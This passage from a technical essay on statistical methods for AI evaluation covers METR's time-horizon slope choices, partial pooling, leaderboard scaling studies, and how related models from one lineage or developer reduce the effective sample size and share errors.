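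The slope also affects the 50% horizon when that horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the data. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the note, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. METR experimentally changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved its results, yet its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

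This happened because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A few unexpected failures there count heavily against a steep curve, so the fit becomes shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The slope implied by the horizons is about 0.6 with the real data and 0.9 after the change. With a free slope, failures on easy tasks can therefore raise the estimated length of the tasks the model can do.

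### Pulling slopes toward zero or toward the average

Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on the squared slope, βⱼ², which METR later described as a mistake. The penalty acts like a normal prior centred on zero, so it pulled every slope estimate toward zero. A slope of zero is implausible because it would mean that a model succeeds equally often at one-minute and ten-hour tasks.

The effect of a shallower curve depends on where a model's horizon lies relative to the tasks. In an invented example, the data give a precise estimate of the success rate at one task length, so changing the slope pivots the curve around that point.

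| AI model | Horizon | Slope 1.0 | Slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 70% success at 2 hours | 50% | 4.7 hours | 5.8 hours |
| | 80% | 70 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Weak, 30% success at 10 minutes | 50% | 4.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| | 80% | 64 seconds | 37 seconds |

METR reports the same pattern in its own results. The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models, lower those of weak ones, and lower 80% horizons generally. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Because the penalty inflated the newest models' horizons and deflated the oldest models' horizons, it also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

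A random-slope model also shrinks each AI model's slope, but toward the average slope, which it estimates from all the AI models. That target is defensible if the slopes are exchangeable. METR tried this kind of shrinkage and found that predictions for new data kept improving as the shrinkage got stronger. Infinitely strong shrinkage would give every AI model the same slope, which is complete pooling of the slopes with no pooling of the horizons.

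For Opus 4.6, the note's figures imply that a common slope of about 0.8 gives a 50% horizon of 8.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. The model's own slope gives 12 hours and 1.2 hours. The choice of slope changes the headline result more than the penalty did, although METR notes that most reasonable choices stay within its wide confidence intervals.

### Prediction on held-out task families

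METR compared the methods using leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each AI model and task family, it removed that model's attempts at all tasks in the family, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the removed results. It left out whole families because tasks in a family can be so similar that results on one reveal the results on another. The common slope had the lowest error of the methods METR tried, both in squared error and in a measure based on the probability assigned to each result.

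The test is slightly biased toward the common slope. When METR removes one AI model's attempts at a task family, the other models' attempts at that family still help determine the common slope, but they don't affect a slope fitted to that model alone. This bias probably explains little of the difference, because a single number shared by about 20 AI models can't contain much information about one family.

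An independent reanalysis also supports this result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with five-fold cross-validation. The common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

A common slope can predict better than varying slopes even if the true slopes differ. Suppose each model's slope estimate has a standard error s_b of 0.2, and the true slopes have a standard deviation τ_b of 0.1. The expected squared error of a model's slope is then 0.040 with its own estimate, 0.010 with the true average and 0.008 with partial pooling. Partial pooling improves on the common slope by only 0.002, and error in estimating τ_b from 20 models could easily cancel that gain. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that real differences in slope are small compared with the noise in each estimate, but it doesn't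 show that they are zero.

Most held-out families also lie within the range of lengths that the remaining tasks cover, so the test provides less evidence about the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models' horizons.

### What makes slopes look different

Slopes can appear to vary because the statistical model has the wrong scale for x. Nguyen and Fithian kept the common slope but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f that can only rise:

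logit(p) = αⱼ − βf(log₂ t).

All the AI models share one flexible curve, f, that relates task length to difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. The shared curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model, which did no better than the common straight line, probably because each curve had too little data.

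The flat stretch in the curve f could produce spurious slope differences between models. If one model has mixed results mostly on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and a stronger model starts failing only on tasks of an hour or more, a straight-line fit would give the stronger model a steeper slope even if both follow the same f. Before concluding that groups respond differently, an analyst should check whether one shared curve explains the difference.

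Variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length also flattens slopes. Some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI models than others, so the average success rate falls more gradually with length than the success rate on a typical task. If the difficulty of tasks of a given length has a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, a slope of 1 for typical tasks becomes about 0.65 for the average. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, this lowers the 80% horizon from 60 minutes to 28.

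The 80% horizon can therefore be calculated for a task of typical difficulty for its length or for a random task of that length. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, gave each task its own difficulty and slope. This is common in educational testing, where a question's slope measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. The reanalysis found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, whereas METR had reported about 15 minutes.

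The reanalysis first concluded that METR's figures describe typical tasks and are far too high. People who work with METR objected that its curve is fitted to all tasks of each length, so the scatter in difficulty has already flattened the slope. The reanalysis's author accepted that METR's method does not compute the horizon for a typical task, but doubted that it computes the horizon for a random task either. A statistician who works with METR had built a different Bayesian model and got 80% horizons for random tasks about twice as high as METR's. He suggested that the main difference was that he treated tasks with measured human times separately from tasks with only estimated times.

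The objection is right that a fitted slope mixes an AI model's real sensitivity to length with the scatter in task difficulty. Since the AI models attempt the same tasks, they share much of that scatter, which is another reason for their slopes to be similar.

Errors in the human times flatten slopes as well. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of 4. A rough correction for this noise reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% with its own slope (from 12 to 7.6 hours), but by only 6% with the common slope (from 8.3 to 7.9 hours). The correction is very uncertain, because adding a similar amount of noise to the data changed the horizon by between 0% and 150%. Still, it suggests that much of the original gap between the two estimates came from noisy task lengths.

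ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including uncertainty about human times widens the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the choice of analysis matters more for a particular AI model's horizon than for the overall trend.

The March note kept separate slopes as METR's main method and presented the common slope as an alternative. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes new diagnostics for time horizons. It also adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks give strong models more chances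 to fail, which makes their individual slopes easier to estimate. The common slope's advantage on the old suite may therefore not carry over to the new one.

### Model size on a public leaderboard

Each AI model's results cover tasks of different lengths, so a slope on task length can vary between models. But each model has only one size, so a slope on size can vary only between larger groups, such as benchmarks or developers. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on six benchmarks. They gave a random intercept and a random slope on size to each architecture, benchmark, contributor and type of post-training, and to combinations of these.

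They then calculated a reliability for the average slope β:

R = β²/(β² + Στ_b²),

where the sum adds up the slope variances from all these sources. The result for raw benchmark scores was 0.53. This number does not measure how precisely the study estimated β. It compares the average effect of size with how much the effect varies from one context to another.

A value of 0.53 means that the standard deviation of the slopes is about 0.94 times their average. If the slopes are normally distributed, roughly one context in seven has a negative slope, meaning larger models score worse there. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the slope variance on their own, and about half when combinations involving a benchmark are included. A single scaling curve for all benchmark scores would therefore predict many of them badly.

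The study reports a reliability of 0.97 for the slope on a latent general factor, an unobserved ability that helps a model on questions from all six benchmarks. A separate factor for each benchmark captures what else its questions have in common. The general factor rises by 1.05 for a tenfold increase in model size, and the reliability implies a standard deviation of only about 0.18 around that slope. Among the benchmark-specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro has a sizeable slope, at 0.52.

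Hardy and colleagues warn that the reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.97 are not directly interchangeable. The difference therefore doesn't show that better statistics made one slope more reliable. Differences between benchmarks count as instability in the lower figure, whereas the general factor leaves them to the benchmark-specific factors. The variance in the higher figure also comes from refitting the model to different samples of questions, so that figure at least partly measures whether the slope depends on the choice of questions. A slope can be stable in that sense and still differ between contributors. The lower figure is the more relevant warning for predicting a score on one benchmark.

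The analysis of raw scores also shows why centring and singular fits matter. It measures size as the base-10 logarithm of billions of parameters, so x is zero for a model with one billion parameters. It also sets the correlations between intercepts and slopes to zero, and so assumes that groups differ least at that size. When the team estimated the correlations freely, the share of variance linked to contributors rose from about 8% to 12%, but the fit was singular, and the data could not settle whether setting the correlations to zero was right. The team reported this fit only as a supplementary result.

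### Families with one or two models each

A company that has trained a small model often wants to predict how well a larger version will do. Model families differ in data and training methods, so it may make sense to give each family its own slope for score against model size. But most families on public leaderboards contain very few models, and when a family has only one, any slope fits its data.

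Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, dealt with this by giving each family its own intercept and all families the same slopes. Their model describes skill k in family i as

θᵢₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ ln s + βₖ₂ ln t + βₖ₃ ln s ln t,

where s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). The intercept represents how efficiently the family turns size and data into skill. They tested predictions of larger models after fitting only the smallest model of a family, and *Sloth* was competitive with simpler scaling laws. When they included the two smallest models, which made separate slopes possible, the results were similar.

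The family intercepts in *Sloth* are free parameters, so data from other families don't help estimate the intercept of a family with one unusual model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared slopes but draws the intercepts from a normal distribution, which shrinks them. Its data covered 168 models from 75 families on one version of the leaderboard and 216 models from 146 families on the other, or about two models per family.

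The framework produces prediction intervals as well as single predictions. For six held-out models, all with smaller relatives in the data, nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed scores. This is encouraging, but the six include base and chat versions of the same models, so they provide fewer than six independent checks. If families differ in slope, intervals based on a common slope will be too narrow, and the error will grow with the distance from the small models to the large one. Cai and colleagues write that families can differ in their sensitivity to size and data, but their statistical model allows only the level to differ.

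Both designs let slopes differ between skills. In the later framework, the coefficient on size is 0.84 for common-sense reasoning and 0.19 for following instructions, with standard errors of about 0.05. Each skill has data from hundreds of models, so these slopes need no pooling.

Random slopes for families would be a compromise between one shared slope and a separate slope for each family. Families with several models would provide the estimates of the average slope and the spread of slopes, τ_b. A family with one model would get roughly the average slope, with added uncertainty because its own slope is unknown. This approach needs enough well-measured families to estimate τ_b, but not several models in every family.

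### An average slope near zero

The opposite problem appears in *DEPART*, the study of multilingual performance. One of its predictors is tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a model uses per word in a given language. On reasoning benchmarks, the average effect of fertility was close to zero, and its 90% interval included zero. But the seven AI models' slopes had a standard deviation of 0.058, so a one-standard-deviation increase in fertility typically changed a model's score by about 6 points more or less than the average. These slope differences accounted for 12.1% of the variance on reasoning and 1.4% on language understanding.

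An analyst who used one common slope would have found almost no effect and might have dropped fertility altogether. The paper argues that high fertility badly hurts some models and barely affects others. That does not quite fit an average slope near zero, because other models would have to do better in high-fertility languages to offset the harm. Splitting words into more pieces is unlikely to help a model, so fertility may partly be a proxy for something else, such as how much text in those languages a developer collected.

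Each model in *DEPART* has results in about 60 languages, enough x values to estimate its own slope, but seven models are too few to estimate precisely how much slopes vary. Even if the study had measured all seven slopes perfectly, a standard deviation of 0.058 calculated from them would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.13. The paper acknowledges that its prior shrinks the individual slopes heavily, so the evidence that slopes differ is stronger than the evidence about which model is most affected.

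### How to choose

When comparing random-slope and common-slope models, evaluators should hold out the kind of data they want to predict. To predict how known AI models will do on new kinds of tasks, they should hold out task families, as METR did. To predict larger members of a known model family, they should hold out large models, as in *Sloth*. To predict a new developer's models, they should hold out whole developers. In that last case, the random-slope and common-slope models make nearly the same central prediction, because there is no data on the new developer's slope. Their intervals differ in width, so evaluators should score the predicted probabilities as well as the distance between prediction and result.

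Enough of the groups must also have several different values of x. If a developer's hundred models are all the same size, they provide no information about its slope on size. For pass-or-fail results, the x values should cover the range where the outcome is uncertain, because tasks that a model always passes or always fails add little information about how quickly its success rate declines.

If slopes differ between groups and the analyst leaves those differences out, the average slope will look too certain. Suppose that ten developers' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that each slope estimate has a standard error of 0.1. As an estimate for developers in general, the average slope then has a standard error of √((0.3² + 0.1²)/10) = 0.10. A model with a common slope would give a standard error of about 0.03, and its 95% intervals would contain the true average less than half the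 time. Including a random slope whose estimated τ_b is small does little harm by comparison, so it is the safer starting point for claims about groups in general.

Slopes can have group-level predictors, just as levels can. If newer AI models have systematically steeper curves, the analyst should replace β with β + γzⱼ, where zⱼ is model j's release date.

Under METR's common slope, every model's 80% time horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about one-fifth, so charts of the two horizons show the same trend by construction. This is acceptable for predicting pass rates, but an evaluator who wants to know whether newer models have become more dependable relative to their 50% horizon has to let the slopes vary, because a common slope rules out any such change.

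## Do models from one lineage or developer count as separate observations?

A leaderboard can list thousands of AI models that descend from far fewer base models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share open models. Anyone can further train, merge or compress a base model and upload the result as a new model.

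In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues use the term pseudo-replication for cases where entries look like independent observations but many of them repeat the same information. An analysis that ignores this understates uncertainty, and its results depend too much on whichever lineage people have copied most. Suppose a leaderboard has ten unrelated models that average 50% and 30 near-copies of another model that all score about 70%. The 40 entries average 65%, while the 11 lineages average 52%. A multilevel model that treats the 40 entries as exchangeable would pull its estimate for a new model with few results towards 65%.

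### The design effect

Suppose n scores come in groups of m, each score has variance σ², and any two scores from the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The second factor, the design effect, is larger than 1 because each score shares some of its variation with m − 1 others. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores whose average would be equally precise. In a random-intercept model, ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups.

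If an evaluation covers 40 models, eight from each of five developers, and the within-developer correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 40 models then provide about as much information about the average score as 9 independent models. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is 3.4 points, compared with 1.6 from the simple formula. A nominal 95% interval based on the simple formula would contain the true average about 64% of the time.

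| Models tested | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from each of 5 developers | 40 | 8.9 |
| 100 from each of 5 developers | 500 | 9.9 |
| 4 from each of 10 developers | 40 | 16 |
| 1 from each of 40 developers | 40 | 40 |

With five developers and this correlation, the effective number can never exceed 10, however many models each developer releases.

The formula requires groups of similar size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates and uses the average group size for m. This can badly overstate the number of independent observations if one group dominates. If one developer has 36 of the 40 models and four others have one each, the average group size is still 8, but a plain average of the 40 scores is only as precise as an average of 2.4 independent models. The right value of m here is the sum of the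 squared group sizes divided by n, which is 32.5. A random-intercept model does better than the plain average because it gives each of the large developer's models less weight. With the variances known, its estimate of the mean is as precise as an average of 5.9 independent models.

When models in a lineage are near-copies, a simpler solution is to keep one model per lineage. If ρ is 0.95, the 40 models in five equal groups provide as much information as 5.2 independent models, so discarding 35 of them loses almost no information. If ρ is 0.5, discarding them reduces the effective number of models from 8.9 to 5.

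### The effective number depends on the question

The figure of 9 applies to an average over AI developers in general. For an average over only these five developers, the standard error is 1.1 points.

Correlation within developers can make some comparisons more precise. Suppose each developer has four base models and four chat models, and the evaluator wants the average difference between the two types. Each developer's general level cancels out, so the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, whereas an analysis that ignored developers would give 3.2. But if the evaluator compares developers that publish their weights with developers that don't, the developer levels don't cancel out and the full design effect applies.

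*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes a similar point about panels of AI models that grade answers. On three language tasks, its 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes when measured by whether each judgement was right, and 2.3 to 3.8 when measured by how well the panel reproduced the spread of human answers.

### Do models from one company make the same mistakes?

Two models can have similar overall scores or get many of the same questions wrong. The design effect for an average over models depends on how similar their overall scores are. Shared mistakes matter when several models vote on an answer, or when an evaluator uses one model's results to predict how another will do on a particular question.

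In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face (13% expected by chance) and 60% on Helm (33% expected by chance). They then regressed this agreement rate on properties of the pair.

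| Change in agreement when both are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | Not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 |

The last row adds three coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for their product. On Helm, two accurate models from different companies therefore agree on wrong answers much more than two average models from the same company. Company and architecture contribute to shared mistakes, but they are not the main reason for them.

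The coefficients' standard errors, 0.001 to 0.005, are probably too small. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so treating the pairs as independent in a regression is itself pseudo-replication. Tieman and Markou (2026) avoid this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by resampling whole models instead of pairs when they calculate their intervals.

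A different measure gives the same result for accurate models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) subtracted the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show by chance. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of questions are both right on 81% of them. After this correction, the models' mistakes still became more similar as their capabilities increased.

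### A study that found no family resemblance

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 open models on 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They measured each error in powers of ten and correlated the models' average errors across questions. The average correlation was 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for pairs from different families, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.36).

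This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the study is a weak test of lineage. Its list of models implies only about 22 same-family pairs, all but one of them between Alibaba's Qwen models. The models within a family also differ in size, so they are not fine-tunes or compressed copies of the same base. A few questions with extremely large or small answers also raised all the correlations. Measures that limit their influence put the average correlation at 0.64 to 0.67, where a difference between families might be easier to see.

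Pairs from the same generation, such as two Qwen3 models, had a correlation of 0.871, compared with 0.824 for other pairs (p = 0.02). This result rests on about six pairs, and Fortuna and Bertalanič did not correct it for multiple tests. It still fits the idea that a shared training recipe matters more than a shared brand name. An analyst who has to choose one grouping should probably group models by generation or base model rather than by company.

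### Votes from different companies

A panel of judges from many companies also provides much less information than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

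9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

With this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). A second formula, which does not assume that all pairs are equally correlated, also gave 2.2 votes.

Only two of the 36 pairs are judges from the same company. Even if those were the two most correlated pairs, the other 34 would still have an average correlation of 0.38, so shared companies can't explain the correlation. Questions that divide people don't explain much of it either. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation dropped to 0.06. But some questions may be hard for language models without being controversial among people. On the questions that all nine judges got wrong, about half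 of the errors were calling two sentences contradictory when they weren't, which looks like a shared bias.

Measuring how independent models are requires comparing their errors, not just their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that its five models provide as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations, because they flagged the same packages more often than chance would predict. Five perfect models would also flag the same packages every time, so this figure counts correct agreement as redundancy.

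*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation may come from the events rather than from similarities between the models, because all forecasters err in the same direction when an event surprises everyone.

### Contributor variance in AI Cartography

The variance decomposition by Hardy and colleagues is the best evidence on how similar related models' overall scores are. With random intercepts but no slopes on model size, benchmarks account for 43% of the variance, contributors for 8.6%, architectures for 4.2% and deployment types (such as chat tuning, merging or compression) for 1.9%. Benchmark difficulty can't change the order of the models, so leaving it out is more informative. Contributors then account for about 15% of the remaining variance and architectures for about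 7%. The paper's figure of about 9% for the contributor share of rank-relevant variance includes benchmark difficulty in the total.

The team tried three ways of defining the groups, and contributors had a larger share than architectures under all of them. But in a Bayesian version the 90% intervals overlapped, at 4% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 9% for architectures, so contributors probably, but not certainly, have the larger share.

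The published shares also imply values of ρ for the design effect. Two models with the same contributor have in common that contributor's general level and its advantage on a particular benchmark. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

| What two models have in common | Correlation of their scores on one benchmark | Effective number of 40 models in five such groups |
|---|---|---|
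| Architecture | 0.12 | 21 |
| Contributor | 0.22 | 16 |
| Architecture and contributor | 0.44 | 10 |
| Architecture, contributor and deployment type | 0.74 | 6.5 |

Some of this similarity may be due to model size, since this version of the statistical model has no term for size. The last two rows are less reliable than the others because most combinations of contributor and architecture never occur on the leaderboard. But the table suggests that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic for closely related models and too high for models that share only an uploader.

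A contributor here means a Hugging Face account combined with whether the base model has disappeared from the site and whether the evaluated model is still there. This differs from the usual sense of a developer, since a hobbyist who fine-tunes Meta's Llama is the contributor rather than Meta. One account can count as several contributors if some of its models are no longer available.

Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor term as the causal effect of a person, because it combines the source of the submission, its availability, documentation habits and unrecorded differences in training. Knowing the contributor group helps predict a score, but the data can't separate the reasons, so the finding doesn't show that who makes a model matters more than its architecture.

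### Four ways to represent related models

The simplest option is one intercept per developer:

θᵢ = μ + u_developer + eᵢ.

This gives every pair of models from one developer the same correlation and every other pair a correlation of zero. Adding a second intercept for lineages nested within developers makes a base model and its chat version more alike than two separate bases from the same company:

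θᵢ = μ + u_developer + v_lineage + eᵢ.

Nesting fails when one company further trains another company's open model. A crossed version keeps the same two terms but defines them separately, one for the company that did the latest training and one for the base model it started from. If two companies train versions of the same base model, those versions share the base-model term.

A fourth option is to calculate the correlations from a family tree. If t is the length of the path between two models in the tree, then

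correlation = e^(−λt),

where λ determines how quickly relatives diverge. An invented example shows how the four structures differ. Company A trains a base model, A1, makes a chat version of it, and later trains a new base, A2, from scratch. Company B fine-tunes A1. The total variance is 1, of which the single developer intercept accounts for 0.5. In the nested and crossed versions, developers account for 0.3 and lineages or bases for 0.4. In the tree, λ is 1, fine-tuning adds a branch of length 0.3, and compression adds one of length 0.05.

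| Model paired with A1-Chat | Developer only | Nested | Crossed | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy of A1-Chat | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Chat version of A2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B's fine-tune of A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Only the tree distinguishes a compressed copy of a model from an ordinary relative. But it treats developer A's two base models as unrelated, although the same people probably trained them on much of the same data. An analyst can fix this by adding a developer intercept to the tree.

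All four structures describe overall levels, but the differences between lineages also vary by question. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) divided models into two halves by owner and found reproducible patterns in which questions favour which family. An analysis of individual answers should therefore include an intercept for each combination of lineage and question. Otherwise, it will treat a weakness shared within a lineage as several independent failures.

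*AI Cartography* crosses architecture with contributor in its variance decomposition, but its regression of general ability on model size has random effects only for contributors. Fine-tunes of one base model by 50 different accounts therefore count as independent in that regression, given their size and type of tuning.

### What linguists gained from a tree

Linguists have compared some of these structures on real data, because related languages raise the same problem as related models. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, describes two weaknesses of giving each language family a single intercept. It treats Spanish as equally similar to Greek and Portuguese, since all three are Indo-European. It also gives every family the same internal correlation, although the Mongolic languages split up less than a thousand years ago and the Afro-Asiatic languages more than ten thousand years ago.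 Developer intercepts have the same weaknesses. They treat a compressed copy of a model and a new base model as equally similar to the developer's other models, and they give a company with one lineage the same internal correlation as a company with ten.

Jäger's examples also show how ignoring relatedness can create a spurious finding. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct speech sounds. A model that treats every language as independent estimates the correlation at 0.39, with a narrow interval. With family intercepts, the correlation is 0.58 between families and slightly negative within them. When the model also includes a phylogenetic tree, changes in the two properties along the branches are unrelated. Jäger concludes that population size does not directly affect the number of sounds and that the link between families probably comes from geography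 and history. Similarly, if one successful lineage of AI models happens to have a particular design feature, hundreds of its descendants can make that feature look like the cause of their scores.

In that study, family intercepts improved a logarithmic measure of predictive accuracy by 726 points over assuming independence, and the tree improved it by another 207, with a standard error of 25. In a study of 422 languages, the gains were 214 and 59. Most of the improvement came from the family intercepts, which are much easier to fit. The tree helped even though it was partly wrong. For example, it places Greek next to the Germanic languages, which historical linguists would reject. An evaluator who doesn't know the full history of every model can therefore reasonably start with lineage intercepts.

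### Where a family tree breaks down

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as one where every model except the root has exactly one parent, and assumes that no intermediate model is missing. Merging violates the one-parent rule because a merged model combines the weights of two or more others. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), a study of image generators, connects each merge to both parents and includes known but untested checkpoints as unlabelled points.

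A network like this can represent merges, but the tree formula may no longer work. Suppose three models are merges of the same two unrelated parents, and each step in the network corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. The shortest path between the parents runs through one of their merges, so the formula gives them a correlation of 0.64, even though merging two models does not make the originals more alike. The five models' correlations are also mathematically impossible, because they give a negative variance to some weighted sums of the scores. It is better to model a merge directly as

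θ_merge = ½θ_A + ½θ_B + δ,

where δ is the amount by which the merge is better or worse than the average of its parents. The parents then remain unrelated, and the merge has a correlation with each of them.

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used a network of 2,934 models linked by lineage to predict answers to individual questions. Their method describes each model by a list of numbers and adds a penalty when directly related models have different numbers. This is a form of partial pooling, because the estimate for a model with few results moves toward those of its parents and children instead of toward the average of all models. Including lineage raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods without it. But the penalty is the same for every link, so the method treats a compressed copy and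 a heavily retrained model as equally close to their parents.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, creates links between models that a family tree based on weights would miss. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on text from its own model R1. A tree based on weights would put the distilled model in Alibaba's lineage, while one based on training text would put it in DeepSeek's. If a company distils a rival's model and doesn't disclose it, an outside evaluator can't add the link to either tree.

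Undisclosed links between models can show up in their answers. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. They knew of no public connection between the two models. An evaluator can look for such pairs by fitting a multilevel model and checking whether any two AI models from supposedly separate lineages have unusually similar residuals.

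Shared training data has a weaker and more widespread effect. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared 20 variants in one controlled family and found that variants trained on the same data had more correlated results. Models from different companies may have correlated results if they were trained on the same public text, even without a common ancestor. The linguistic equivalent is contact between neighbouring languages, which Jäger's tree also leaves out.

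Analysts can also measure similarity from models' behaviour instead of their ancestry. Tieman and Markou compared the way 38 models wrote answers to 100 open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Pairs whose answers differed more were less likely to share wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.22, so this measure could supplement lineage labels but is too weak to replace them.

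### What a developer intercept means

A developer intercept describes how far a developer's models tend to score above or below other models with the same predictors. It helps predict the score of the developer's next model, and it stops an analysis from counting eight similar models as eight independent ones. However, data from only five developers give a poor estimate of how much developers differ in general.

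The developer's intercept can reflect several things besides skill, so it is not a measure of skill. If a company's models score 0.4 higher in log-odds than others with the same compute and release date, the company may have better data or engineers, but it may also release only its best training runs, prepare its models for this benchmark or build on another company's strong base. A rival that hired its engineers would therefore not necessarily gain the same 0.4.

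The meaning of a developer's intercept also depends on the other terms in the model. If the model has no term for the base model, a company that mainly fine-tunes a strong open model gets credit for the original developer's work. If it has one, the intercept describes what the company adds to its base models. But the data can separate the company's effect from the base model's only if some companies work with several base models or several companies work with the same one.

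With a constant intercept, a company's 2023 model is also as informative about its next release as last month's model. If staff, data and methods change, the correlation between models should decline with the time between their releases, as it does with distance in a tree.

The standard model treats developers' intercepts as independent draws, so it cannot represent two companies that are unusually similar. The evidence on shared errors suggests that leading companies' models may be more alike than this assumes. This may matter little for a claim about today's models on a particular benchmark, but if the claim is about AI developers in general, even one model from each of 40 companies could provide less information than 40 independent observations.

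## What if some groups belong to a different population, or their scores are missing for a reason?

A multilevel model can include recorded differences such as release date, training compute and lineage, but other differences are unrecorded. One task family may have a faulty grader, one AI model may have seen the answers in training, and one developer may have published only its better results. The random-intercept model still assumes that every true value is drawn from one normal distribution and that nobody selected which scores are available.

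### An outlier and two clusters

Suppose nine task families have true pass rates around 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a tenth family has a true rate of 0.90. Each family has 40 questions. A single normal distribution fitted to all ten has a mean of 0.54 and a τ of 0.135, nearly three times the value for the nine ordinary families, so the weight on a family's own score rises from 0.29 to 0.75.

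This makes the estimates worse for both the outlier and the other families. If the tenth family scores 0.90, its estimate drops to 0.81, even though 36 passes out of 40 are strong evidence of a higher rate. An ordinary family that scores 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.58, whereas pooling it only with the other ordinary families would give 0.53. The expected squared error for the ordinary families roughly doubles, from 0.0018 to 0.0037, which is still lower than the 0.0063 they would have without pooling.

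A normal distribution fits poorly when families form two clusters. If half the families have a true rate of 0.30 and half have 0.80, the normal distribution peaks at 0.55, where there are no families, and the model predicts that rate for an untested family. It estimates 0.69 for a family that passes 4 of 5 questions. A model that allowed for two clusters would give that family a 94% chance of belonging to the upper one and estimate its rate at 0.77. After 3 passes out of 5, the two-cluster model's average is 0.60, which is also a rate no family has, but its posterior distribution has a peak at each cluster. An evaluator should then report both possibilities instead of the average.

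### Heavy tails and mixtures

One repair is to replace the normal distribution with one that makes extreme values less surprising. The usual choice is Student's t distribution,

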